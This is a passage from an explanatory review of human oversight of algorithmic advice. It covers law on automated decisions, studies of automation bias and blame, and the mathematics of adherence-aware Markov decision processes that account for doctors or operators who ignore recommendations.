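"Authority" may prove to be the most useful word in these articles, since an employee who could lose her job for overriding an algorithm has no real authority over it. Awareness of automation bias is likely to achieve less. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experimental research and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias.

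Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, laws that authorise the practice and explicit consent. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to banks. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. In this case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

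The legal test is how much the system influences the decision, and a human signature alone doesn't show that. But refusals that match the scores show only agreement, and the court did not explain how to measure influence from a record of them.

American law uses a related idea to decide which medical software needs regulation. Under a 2016 statute, software that advises health professionals can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2022 guidance on this rule treated software that gives a single specific recommendation as a device. Under the January 2026 revision, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software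 meets the other conditions. The rule requires that doctors be able to review the reasoning, but the developer doesn't have to show that they do. If a doctor accepts a bad recommendation, state malpractice law still decides whether she is liable.

### Do these rules protect anyone?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argues that people generally can't do what the policies ask, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and rarely improve on the algorithm's results. He also argues that the policies make it acceptable to adopt a flawed tool, since a person will supposedly catch its errors, and let the vendor and the agency blame that person for the errors that get through. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at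 all, and to show with evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it.

Green proposes that agencies prove human oversight effective before using a tool. The best reply is that oversight sometimes does work, as it did with the child-protection workers in Allegheny County and the better bail judges. Oversight also gives a defendant or patient somebody to argue with. An agency that had to prove its oversight effective first might keep making unaided decisions that are worse. But this reply defends oversight only where somebody has tested it, and Green asks for that test. His proposal has the merit of putting the burden of proof on the agency that wants the tool, though it also delays the tool's use, which matters most where the unaided decisions are poor.

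Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examines who is blamed when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb moral and legal blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public discussion concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish points out that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them when they most needed that practice.

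In the juror experiments, doctors who made a mistake by following the AI were rated higher than those who made one by going against its advice. The radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed did slightly better with jurors than the one who had no AI. Operators in these studies took extra blame mainly when they disagreed with the AI. This partly supports Elish, because it protects the technology's reputation, but it also means that operators can reduce their blame by agreeing with the system. Half of the jurors still sided against the radiologist who missed the bleed along with the AI.

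If accountability for accuracy makes people check advice, as Skitka and colleagues found, excusing operators is a poor solution. Holding the manufacturer liable as well would keep that incentive. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so an injured patient can claim against its maker. The patient will normally have to show that the software was defective, although courts may presume this in some technically complex cases. Showing a defect could be difficult when the system is right 95% of the time, and the doctor who accepted its wrong advice may be much easier to sue.

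## How can the chance of being overruled be built into the decision model?

A designer can do little about most of the reasons people override advice, but she can estimate how often they follow it and what they do otherwise, then compute the recommendations that work best under those conditions. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show how to do this for a sequence of decisions with a model they call the adherence-aware Markov decision process (MDP). It adds the two estimates to an ordinary MDP as the adherence level θ and the baseline policy. Accounting for them changes the best recommendations greatly in some problems and not at all in others.

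### The modified Bellman equation

The usual way to solve an MDP is to work out the value v(s) of each state s, which is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards. Write r(s, a) for the expected reward from taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that the next state is s′. The value of taking action a now is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + λ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

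where Σ adds up over all possible next states. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, sets the value of a state equal to the value of the best action there:

v(s) = max over a of Q(s, a).

The system recommends the action with the highest Q, and the equation assumes that the decision-maker takes it. In the adherence-aware MDP, she instead carries out the effective policy:

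effective policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy.

With probability 1 − θ, she takes her habitual action, written b(s), so the equation becomes

v(s) = max over a of [ θ × Q(s, a) + (1 − θ) × Q(s, b(s)) ].

The second term is the same whatever the system recommends in state s, so it doesn't affect which recommendation is best there. Adherence affects the choice only through the values of later states, which are lower because she may ignore advice there too. The system should therefore recommend the action that would be best if she followed it this time, allowing for the chance that she ignores advice later.

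Solving the new equation needs no new software. Define altered rewards and altered transition probabilities:

r′(s, a) = θ × r(s, a) + (1 − θ) × r(s, b(s))

P′(s′ | s, a) = θ × P(s′ | s, a) + (1 − θ) × P(s′ | s, b(s))

Substituting these gives

v(s) = max over a of [ r′(s, a) + λ × Σ P′(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ],

which is the Bellman equation of an ordinary MDP. In this second MDP, the action is "advise drug A", and its consequences already include the chance that the doctor gives drug B. Shani and colleagues (2019) had called this a surrogate MDP when they used it for learning programs that deliberately try random actions some of the time. Those programs' designers can choose how often to try random actions, whereas here θ is a fact about the decision-maker that the designer has to accept.

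Because the surrogate is an ordinary MDP, there is always a best recommendation policy that assigns one fixed action to each state, even though what patients receive is partly random. Value iteration can find this policy by starting with a guess for every v(s) and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation. Each pass multiplies the largest error by λ or less, so cutting the error by a factor of 1,000 takes at most ten passes when λ = 0.5 but can take nearly 700 when λ = 0.99.

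### A new treatment that the doctor mishandles

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use a five-state example to illustrate the danger of ignoring adherence. They suggest that one state could represent a newly introduced treatment that the doctor isn't used to prescribing. The table extends this medical interpretation to the other states.

| State | Reward per period | What the doctor does by habit | What the system advises |
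|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First visit | 0 | Starts the standard treatment (state 3) | Start the new treatment (state 2) |
| 2. On the new treatment | 0.1 | Wrong follow-up (state 5) | Right follow-up (state 4) |
| 3. On the standard treatment | 0 | Right follow-up (state 4) | Wrong follow-up (state 5) |
| 4. Well, permanently | 1 | – | – |
| 5. Ill, permanently | 0 | – | – |

With a discount factor of 0.5, being well from some period onwards is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 at the start of that period. Under the doctor's habits, the patient is well from the third period, so the baseline return is 0.25 × 2 = 0.50. If the doctor always follows the advice, the patient also gets the new treatment's early benefit, worth 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 after discounting, which raises the return to 0.55.

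The advice for state 3 is bad, but it does no harm if the doctor always follows the system, because then no patient starts the standard treatment. A designer who assumes the doctor always complies and looks only at the return from the first visit has no reason to prefer the right follow-up in state 3.

Now suppose the doctor decides afresh each time whether to follow the advice, with probability θ. A patient can have four histories.

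| What happens | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|
| New treatment, right follow-up | θ² | 0.55 |
| New treatment, wrong follow-up | θ(1 − θ) | 0.05 |
| Standard treatment, wrong follow-up (as advised) | (1 − θ)θ | 0 |
| Standard treatment, right follow-up (from habit) | (1 − θ)² | 0.50 |

Multiplying and adding gives a return of

0.5 + θ × (θ − 0.95).

The return exceeds the baseline's 0.50 only if θ is above 0.95. It is 0.275 at θ = 0.5 and 0.455 at θ = 0.9, so a doctor who follows nine out of ten recommendations gets worse results than she would by ignoring the system.

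Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also give a formula for the adherence level at which the best advice changes, and with these numbers it comes to 0.90. Both figures are correct. The 0.95 is the break-even point for the advice in the table, while the derivation of 0.90 in the paper's appendix uses the best possible advice, including the right follow-up for patients on the standard treatment. The third history then yields 0.50 instead of 0, and the return becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × θ × (θ − 0.9).

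The modified Bellman equation gives the same threshold of θ = 0.90. State 4 is worth 2. In state 3, the doctor's habit and the best advice agree, so the state is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. In state 2, she gives the right follow-up only with probability θ, so the state is worth 0.1 + 0.5 × θ × 2 = 0.1 + θ. The system should recommend the new treatment only if 0.1 + θ is more than 1, which means θ must be above 0.9. Below that, it should recommend what the doctor already does.

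| θ | No advice | Advice in the table above | Same advice, with state 3 corrected | Adherence-aware advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 0.95 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.524 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.400 | 0.500 |

The original advice therefore has two faults. It sends patients to a treatment that the doctor mishandles, and it gives bad instructions for patients in states they reach only because she ignored an earlier recommendation. Correcting the second fault does no harm at any θ, and value iteration avoids it automatically because it computes the best action in every state. Avoiding the first fault requires estimating θ and knowing what the doctor does by habit.

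### How large the loss can be

Obedience-based advice (advice that is best if people always follow it) can do arbitrarily worse than no advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove this for any θ strictly between 0 and 1, using the five-state example with a discount factor λ close to 1. With λ = 0.99 and θ = 0.9, the baseline return is 98.0 and the return under the original advice is 80.5. With λ = 0.999, the loss is about ten times larger. The theorem doesn't depend on the bad instruction in state 3, because even with that instruction corrected, the loss still grows without limit as λ approaches 1, at about half the rate.

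"Arbitrarily large" describes the absolute loss. In both of these cases the doctor loses about 18% of the baseline return, and that return grows because the patient's later health counts for more. It is more useful for a designer to know that very high adherence may not be enough. With λ = 0.99, staying well is worth 100 while the new treatment's early benefit is still 0.1, so even a small chance of the wrong follow-up outweighs the benefit. The new treatment is worth recommending only to a doctor who follows more than about 99.9% of the advice.

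If the model is correct, adherence-aware advice can't do worse than the baseline, because the designer can always recommend what the doctor already does. The doctor will then do it whether or not she follows the advice.

### Why the advice changes in steps

In the five-state example, the best advice is the same for every θ up to 0.9 and then switches. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, in general, the range from 0 to 1 divides into finitely many intervals, with one set of recommendations best throughout each. There are only finitely many ways to assign one action to each state, and the return of each is a smooth function of θ (a ratio of two polynomials). Two such curves either coincide or cross finitely many times, so the best set of recommendations can change only finitely many times.

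The designer therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of θ unless the estimate is near a switching point. She can also ignore adherence if θ is close enough to 1, although how close depends on the problem. In the five-state example, the corrected obedience-based advice remains the best down to θ = 0.9.

They also state that recommending the baseline is always best when θ is close enough to 0, but this is not true in general. Suppose a doctor has a single decision to make and would by habit give a useless drug. Even if she follows advice only 1% of the time, recommending the good drug does better than recommending the useless one. All advice is equally good at θ = 0, because she ignores it, but not at small positive values of θ. Their narrower formal result does hold. If recommending the baseline is best at some adherence level, it is also best at every lower one.

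Another result is that if the doctor's habits already achieve the best possible value from some state, the system can recommend her habitual action there whatever θ is. In the example, this is true of patients on the standard treatment.

### Planning for the worst

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet consider a designer who knows only that a doctor follows advice with probability at least θ, and who plans for the most harmful way the doctor's adherence could vary, by state, over time or both. They show that the best advice for this worst case is also the best advice for a doctor whose adherence is always exactly θ. This partly answers the concern that a single number is too crude to describe a person who has reasons for what she does.

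The best advice in each state is at least as good as the doctor's habit there, because the designer could have recommended the habit. Ignoring the advice therefore never helps, and the adversary does the most harm by ignoring it as often as the limit allows. A designer who knows only that θ lies in some range should therefore plan for the lowest value in that range, so she needs to estimate only a lower bound on θ.

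This caution can lower the return. If the designer of the treatment system knows only that θ is between 0.85 and 1, she will plan for 0.85 and recommend the standard treatment, which returns 0.50 for certain. Recommending the new treatment, with the right follow-up in state 3, would have returned 0.55 with a fully obedient doctor and 0.479 with one whose θ is 0.85.

The equivalence also holds only for the best advice. With the original five-state advice, the lowest return comes at θ = 0.475, in the middle of the range. A designer who tested that advice only at the lowest adherence she expected, say 0.1, would find a return of 0.415 and miss the lower return of 0.274.

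### Does she decide once or every time?

The five-state result depends on the doctor deciding afresh at each step whether to follow the advice. Suppose instead that she decides once, at the first visit, whether to follow the system for the patient's whole course of treatment. The return is then simply

θ × R(recommended policy) + (1 − θ) × R(baseline policy).

The best advice is now the policy with the highest return under full obedience, whatever θ is. At θ = 0.5, the five-state advice returns 0.525 if the doctor follows the system for half of her patients, compared with 0.275 if she follows it for half of her decisions.

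So a hospital may be able to remove the problem without raising adherence. If doctors who choose the new treatment also commit to its follow-up protocol, no patient gets the new treatment with the wrong follow-up. This works only if the doctors keep to the protocol, and it prevents them from changing course when the patient's condition calls for it.

Most doctors probably fall somewhere between deciding once whether to follow the advice and deciding anew each time, because someone who followed yesterday's advice is more likely to follow today's. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that their model is exact when random decisions to follow the advice are independent from one period to the next. They leave open whether it still gives the best advice when those decisions depend on earlier ones.

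### When she will accept only a few changes

A doctor may be willing to change her practice in a few situations but not in many. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model this as a limit k on the number of states in which she adopts the advice. This limit makes the problem much harder to compute, because the value of adopting the advice in one state depends on the other states in which she adopts it.

The five-state example, with the follow-up in state 3 corrected, shows why. If the doctor starts using the new treatment but keeps her old follow-up, the return falls from 0.50 to 0.05. If she learns the new follow-up but never uses the treatment, the return stays at 0.50. If she makes both changes, it rises to 0.55. With 100 states and a limit of 20 changes, there are more than 500 billion billion ways to choose them, and judging each change separately doesn't identify the best set.

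They prove that the problem is APX-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a certain fixed percentage of the correct one, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The printed theorem is about finding the set of accepted changes that does the most harm. But the proof starts from the problem of choosing which k products a shop should display to earn the most, so it supports the claim for the most helpful set. The claim for the most harmful set would need a further argument. They also write the printed problem as a mixed-integer program, a standard form that commercial solvers can handle, though solving time may grow quickly with the number of states.

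### Two simulations

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet ran two simulations, both with a discount factor of 0.99, to see how much adherence matters in less contrived problems. They measured the loss as the percentage by which advice that assumes obedience performs worse than advice that accounts for adherence.

In the first, a machine wears out through a series of conditions until it breaks, and in each period an operator can repair it or wait. A working machine earns 20 per period, a machine in normal repair 18, one in long repair 10 and a broken one 0. If the operator always follows the advice, the best policy is to wait while the machine is in its four best conditions and repair it after that. If the operator's habit is never to repair, this policy loses nothing when θ is 0.88 or more, but loses up to 13.34% at lower values, probably because an operator who often ignores a recommendation to repair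 needs to get it earlier. If the operator's habit is to repair the machine once it has broken, the loss is about 0.5% or less for θ above 0.35 and reaches 4.01% below that.

The second simulation is a simplified medical problem with five levels of illness, plus death. In each period, the patient gets a low, medium or high dose of a drug. The reward is 20 for a low dose, 15 for a medium dose and 10 for a high dose, because lower doses are less invasive. Death earns nothing. If every recommendation is followed, the best policy is a low dose in the two healthiest states and a high dose in the other three.

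| What happens when nobody follows the advice | Largest loss from ignoring adherence | Obedience-based advice remains best when θ is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Always a low dose | 6.52% | 0.82 |
| Always a medium dose | 0.97% | 0.51 |
| Always a high dose | Close to 0% | 0.20 |

The loss depends on the baseline as much as on θ. A designer who knew that θ was 0.6 would also need to know which dose doctors usually give, because the advice should change if that dose is low but not if it is medium or high. This asymmetry makes sense if a low dose in a severe illness risks the patient's life, while a high dose in a mild illness only makes the treatment more unpleasant than necessary.

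Adherence in practice can be low enough for this to matter. The car-parts merchants described earlier had a θ of at most 0.29, and the rough estimate for the judge in Dane County was 0.19. In the machine simulation, small changes in θ between 0 and 0.2 make a large difference to the loss.

These losses are much smaller than the theorem about unlimited loss might suggest, and they come from small problems with simplified rewards and no real operators or patients. The simulations are therefore good evidence that the size of the problem varies a great deal, but weak evidence of how large it would be in a particular hospital. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet advise practitioners to compute a policy's return across the whole range of adherence levels before deploying it. This check takes little work once the designer has a model of the problem and an estimate of the baseline, and it would have exposed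 the fault in the five-state advice.

### One-off decisions

As the first section explained, adherence doesn't change the best advice for a single decision if θ is the same whatever the system recommends. Suppose the right change to a patient's dose is an increase of 10 units. The cost of any other change is the square of the error, so no change at all costs 100. A doctor who ignores the advice leaves the dose alone. If she follows 40% of all recommendations, advising 10 has an expected cost of

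0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 100 = 60,

and advising 6 has an expected cost of

0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 100 = 66.4.

So lower adherence makes advice less useful but doesn't change which advice is best. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the same holds for a long series of decisions if the action taken in one doesn't affect the situation in the next, as when a doctor sees unrelated patients.

### Advice that people are more likely to follow

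As with the bold and moderate doses in the first section, the best advice can change if adherence depends on the recommendation. Suppose the doctor follows a recommendation of 10 only 40% of the time, as before, but follows a recommendation of 6 in 90% of cases. The expected cost of advising 6 is now

0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 100 = 24.4,

less than half the 60 that comes from advising the correct dose.

To find the best recommendation, the designer needs to know how adherence falls as the recommended change grows. Suppose the doctor follows 90% of recommended changes of up to 6 units, and this rate falls by 12.5 percentage points for each unit above that.

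| Advised increase | How often she follows it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 32.5 |
| 6 | 90% | 24.4 |
| 7 | 77.5% | 29.5 |
| 8 | 65% | 37.6 |
| 10 | 40% | 60.0 |

In a one-off decision, the best recommendation maximizes the chance that she follows it multiplied by the improvement over her habit if she does. An increase of 6 does well because it brings 84% of the possible improvement and she accepts it far more often than an increase of 10. If increases below 8 units had no medical effect, advising 6 would achieve nothing, even if she accepted it. A later section discusses whether it is honest to advise 6 when 10 is the right dose.

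Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend their model to this case. The obvious approach is to apply the mixture formula separately to each action with its own adherence level, but the resulting probabilities may not add up to 1. Suppose the system recommends 200 ml, the doctor's habit is 100 ml, and the adherence levels are 0.7 for recommendations of 200 and 0.9 for recommendations of 100. The formula gives 200 ml a probability of 0.7 and 100 ml a probability of 0.1, which leaves 0.2 unaccounted for. Their solution is to have the system make its recommendation first. The doctor then follows it with the probability attached to that action, written θ(s, a), and otherwise does what she habitually does. The Bellman equation becomes

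v(s) = max over a of [ Q(s, b(s)) + θ(s, a) × (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b(s))) ].

This too reduces to an ordinary MDP with altered rewards and transitions. But θ no longer cancels out when actions are compared, so it can change the advice even in the last decision of a series. If adherence depends only on the state, for example because doctors override more when a patient is critically ill, the earlier results still hold and the designer uses a different θ for each state.

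People may also respond by doing something that is neither the advice nor their habit. Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, allow for this in a one-off decision, such as how hard a driver should accelerate behind another car. They choose the recommendation with the lowest expected loss over everything the person might do in response:

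J(r) = Σ P(a | r, x) × ℓ(a, x).

Here r is the recommendation, x the situation, a the chosen action, ℓ the loss, and P(a | r, x) the response distribution. The dose example is the special case in which the doctor either follows the advice or changes nothing. The same idea would work in an MDP by averaging the rewards and transitions over the response distribution instead of over two actions.

The general form can also favour exaggerated advice. If the doctor always moves halfway towards a recommendation, as many of the pension savers in the earlier experiment roughly did, advising an increase of 20 would lead her to choose an increase of exactly 10. A designer will moderate the advice if they assume that doctors either follow or ignore it, but exaggerate it if they assume that doctors move halfway. The wrong assumption would make the results worse, so the response distribution matters more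 here than in the models with a fixed θ.

It is also much harder to estimate, as the next section discusses. Ma and colleagues point out that a designer who knows only an upper limit on how often people depart from advice can still rule out some recommendations, without any data on what people do instead. In the dose example, suppose the doctor follows every recommendation at least 90% of the time, and no choice she makes could lead to a loss above 100. Advising 10 then has an expected loss of at most 0.1 × 100 = 10. Advising 6 has an expected loss of at least 0.9 × 16 = 14.4, so the designer can discard it.

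### Is more adherence always better?

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the return from the best adherence-aware advice never falls as adherence, θ, rises. Suppose a doctor's adherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The designer could give the old advice two-thirds of the time and recommend the doctor's habit the rest of the time. The doctor would still carry out the old advice in 0.9 × 2/3 = 60% of cases, so the return would be unchanged. The best advice at 0.9 must do at least as well. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet conclude that trying to increase adherence is always beneficial.

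That conclusion holds only under the model's assumptions, one of which is that the designer updates the advice as adherence changes. If a training course raised the doctor's adherence to the original five-state advice from 0.1 to 0.5 and the advice stayed the same, the return would fall from 0.415 to 0.275.

The system's model of the problem also has to be correct. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give a second version of the five-state example in which state 5 gives a reward of 2 per period instead of 0. The doctor's habitual follow-up to the new treatment is now better than the system's, while the system's advice is better for patients on the standard treatment, so each sometimes corrects the other's mistake. The return is 0.50 if the doctor never follows the advice, 0.55 if she always does, and nearly 0.78 if she follows it about half the time. This complementarity can occur in the model only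 if neither the doctor's policy nor the system's is the best available. A system with a correct model would have recommended the new treatment followed by state 5, for a return of 1.05. For the rest of the paper, they assume that the system's model is correct, which rules out such cases.

The remaining assumption is that the decision-maker has no private information, or at least that it doesn't affect when she follows the advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug benefits 95% of patients by 1 and harms the other 5%, who have an allergy, by 10. The average effect is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, and the system has no data on the allergy, so it recommends the drug for everyone. The doctor's habit is not to prescribe it, which gives a return of 0.

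| Which recommendations the doctor follows | θ | Return predicted by the model | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 95% of them, at random | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| All except those for allergic patients | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| Only those for allergic patients | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.50 |

Persuading the third doctor to follow the last 5% of recommendations would cut the return by more than half, but a designer who looks only at θ will conclude that it would raise the return slightly. The second and third doctors have the same θ, and only the outcomes for the patients they treated differently could distinguish them.

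The guarantee that adherence-aware advice never does worse than the baseline may not hold for the fourth doctor. She might, for instance, mistake a sign of the allergy for a sign that the patient needs the drug. Planning for the worst doesn't protect against this, because the imaginary adversary described above can vary adherence by state and over time but can't use facts missing from the model's states. Such mistakes are plausible, since the low-skill bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than a model of their own habits.

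Treating departures from the recommendation as random is a reasonable starting point when the designer knows nothing about the reasons for them, and it does little harm when those reasons are unrelated to the outcome. But an institution can't use this assumption to justify pressing its staff to comply. It would need evidence that overriding the advice led to worse outcomes than following it would have in the same cases.

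## How can a system learn how its user will respond?

The recommendations in the previous section depend on the decision-maker's habits (the baseline policy) and on how often she acts on advice instead (θ). A hospital that installs a new system usually knows neither. The system can estimate θ from her choices while it advises her, but many of her choices don't reveal whether she followed the advice. In more realistic models, her willingness to follow advice depends on her state of mind or on the advice she has already received. These models need much more data, and nearly all the evidence for them comes from simulated people.

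### Estimating θ while giving advice

Faros and colleagues designed a method for a system that has a record of the decision-maker's habits but no value for θ and no model of what each action leads to. It adapts Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. Q-learning keeps a table in which each entry, Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s. After every decision, it updates one entry based on what happened.

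The adherence-aware version first updates its estimate of θ. If the estimate after n decisions is θ̂, the new estimate is

(n × θ̂ + y) / (n + 1),

where y is 1 if she followed the advice and 0 if she kept to her habit. This is simply the share of recommendations she has followed so far. If she followed 7 of the first 10 and follows the next one, the estimate rises from 0.70 to 8/11, or about 0.73.

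The program then calculates a target for the action she took, using the reward r and the next state s′:

target = r + λ × [ θ̂ × (highest Q in s′) + (1 − θ̂) × Q(s′, b(s′)) ].

The expression in square brackets is the value of the next state if she follows the best advice there with probability θ̂ and otherwise takes her habitual action, b(s′). Finally, the program moves the entry part of the way towards the target:

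new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × (target − Q(s, a)).

The step size α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an entry is 50, the reward is 8, λ is 0.9 and θ̂ is 0.7, and that in the next state the best action is worth 60 and the habitual one 40. The target is 8 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40) = 56.6, so with α = 0.1 the entry rises to 50.66. Ordinary Q-learning would assume she takes the best action next time, so its target would be 62. Both versions update the entry for the action she actually took, so they also learn the consequences of actions when she overrides a recommendation.

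Faros and colleagues prove that the table converges to the correct values if the rewards are bounded and the step sizes for each entry meet two conditions. The steps must add up to infinity, so that the program can recover from any bad starting guess, and their squares must add up to a finite number, so that random variation averages out. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both. (The printed proof analyses a slightly different calculation from the one in the algorithm, but the standard argument for Q-learning covers the algorithm too.)

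The first condition is hard to meet in high-stakes work, because the steps for an entry can add up to infinity only if the decision-maker takes that action in that state again and again. To learn the value of every dose, the system would sometimes have to recommend doses it doesn't rate highly, and the doctor would have to give them.

The main test is a simulated shop. Each period, the shopkeeper orders between 0 and 100 units of a product, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Her habit is to place a fixed order once stock falls to a threshold. Her reward is the income from sales minus the costs of ordering and storage. With θ set to 0.7, the adherence-aware method earned more on average than either ordinary Q-learning or the shopkeeper's habits alone. When θ was below 0.5, it did only slightly better than her habits, but above 0.5 it clearly beat both alternatives.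 A simulated machine-repair problem gave similar results.

The simulations suggest that allowing for θ beats ignoring it, but they don't show that the method found the best advice. They used a constant step size of 0.9, which violates the second condition, so the convergence proof doesn't apply to them. Each update replaced 90% of an entry with the latest outcome, even though demand was random. The table for one product has 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries, but the paper tracks the inventory example for only 10,000 steps. If each step updates one entry, some entries never changed from their starting values.

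### When her choice reveals nothing

A more basic problem with the running estimate of θ is that if the system recommends what the decision-maker would have done anyway, nobody can tell from her choice whether she followed the advice.

Suppose she makes 100 decisions. In 60 of them the recommendation matches her habit, and she does what both suggest. In the other 40 she follows the recommendation 20 times and keeps to her habit 20 times. The estimate of θ depends on how the system treats the 60 decisions where the recommendation and her habit agree.

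| How the system treats the 60 matching cases | Estimate of θ |
|---|---|
| Counts them as followed | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| Counts them as ignored | 20/100 = 0.20 |
| Leaves them out | 20/40 = 0.50 |

Only the last estimate is right. Faros and colleagues define y as 1 when the chosen action is the recommended one and 0 when it is the habitual one, so y could be either in the 60 cases where her habit matches the recommendation. They assume that she always has the same habitual action in a given state, which lets the system recognise it, but this doesn't help in those cases. A program that checks first for a match with the recommendation will count her as following the advice in all 60, and its estimate of θ will be her agreement rate.

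This error can change the advice. In the five-state example from the previous section, the new treatment is worth recommending only if θ is above 0.9. Suppose a doctor's true θ is 0.8 and the recommendations match her habits in 60% of her decisions. Her agreement rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. A system that uses this rate as θ recommends the new treatment, and the return falls from 0.50 to 0.46.

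Leaving out the matching cases removes the error, but it can also stop the system from learning. A system that underestimates θ may always recommend what the doctor habitually does. Every case is then a matching case and is left out, so the estimate never changes. Similarly, the doctor in the biopsy example never learned whether the machine was better than she was. The system could keep learning by occasionally recommending something else where the risk is small. A hospital could also ask doctors to record their choice before they see the advice, as clinicians did in one of the insulin studies described earlier, though this takes time and may make them more attached to their first choice.

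Habits also vary, so a doctor may sometimes give the dose the system would recommend even without its advice. The hospital then has to compare how often she gives that dose with and without the advice, as in the estimate for the Dane County judge. This requires data from a period or a group of patients without advice.

### A decision-maker whose state of mind is hidden

A model with a single θ also doesn't distinguish between refusals, although the same person may follow advice one day and ignore it when she is tired or annoyed. *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* (Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos, 2024) gives the decision-maker an internal state, which can represent her self-confidence, her openness to advice or how she interprets the situation. Her action depends on this state and on the recommendation, and the state changes over time, partly in response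 to the advice.

The system can't see the user's internal state, so it calculates a probability for each possible state from its past recommendations, the user's actions and the readings they both receive. This set of probabilities is called a belief. The system keeps another belief about the patient or machine, whose true condition may also be hidden. Because the problem has hidden states, it is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Dave and colleagues prove that a system with a correct model of the user can keep the two beliefs separate and still find the best recommendations. With 100 possible machine conditions and 20 internal states, it has to track 120 probabilities instead of 2,000.

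In their simulated example, an operator can keep a machine producing, inspect it, or carry out a small or a major repair. When motivated, she follows nearly all advice, except that she never makes small repairs and keeps producing instead. A major repair leaves her unmotivated for one period, in which she almost always keeps producing.

Suppose the system puts the chance that she is motivated at 80% and recommends an inspection, but she keeps producing. A motivated operator would do that 1% of the time and an unmotivated one 99% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she was motivated is now

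0.8 × 0.01 / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) ≈ 4%.

But her motivation always returns after one period, so the system should expect her to follow the next recommendation to inspect. In this case, her refusal would have wrongly lowered a running estimate of θ.

The paper's printed formula for updating the belief about the operator omits the action she chose, which is the best evidence of her motivation. This looks like a mistake, because the simulated example does use her record of following recent advice. The two beliefs can still be separate if the formula includes the action.

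No designer has an exact model of a person, so Dave and colleagues define an approximate human model. It has a summary of the history so far and a rule that predicts, from that summary and the recommendation, how likely she is to take each action. A designer can choose the summary by hand, for example whether she followed the last two recommendations, or train a neural network to find one. The model's error ε is the largest gap between predicted and true probabilities over all possible histories. If the model predicts that she will follow the advice 70% of the time and she actually follows it 60% of the time, the gap is 0.1. Dave and colleagues prove that the return falls short of the best possible by at most

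4ε × [ r_max + Σ λᵗ × (V_max + r_max) ],

where r_max is the highest reward in one step, V_max is an upper limit on the values the system calculates, and Σ adds up over the steps from t = 1 to the last.

This guarantee is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, λ = 0.95 and 20 further steps, the bound is about 700 × ε, while the highest possible return is about 13. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the model's predictions are accurate to within about 2 percentage points for every history. A designer can check this against data for common histories, but not for rare ones, such as most emergencies.

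The simulation gives a better idea of what the model can achieve. The table shows the average total reward over 100 runs under the most natural of the paper's three reward schemes.

| | 10 periods | 20 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that assumes obedience, always carried out | 14.0 | 26.5 |
| Advice that assumes obedience, given to the operator | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Advice adapted to the operator | 8.2 | 14.5 |

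The adapted advice recovered about half of the reward lost through the operator's behaviour. It made almost no difference under another reward scheme that discouraged repairs, because the system rarely recommended the repairs that the operator skipped or resented.

To train the model, the researchers simulated 10,000 sequences of 50 decisions each. A real operator making 20 decisions each working day would need about 100 years to make that many. A company could pool data from many operators, but the model would then describe an average operator instead of the one receiving the advice.

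### What if she knows more than the system?

Dave and colleagues assume that the person and the system receive the same observations, so the person never knows more than the system does. They defend this in one sentence, saying that it holds in most such applications because an AI platform can take in large amounts of data.

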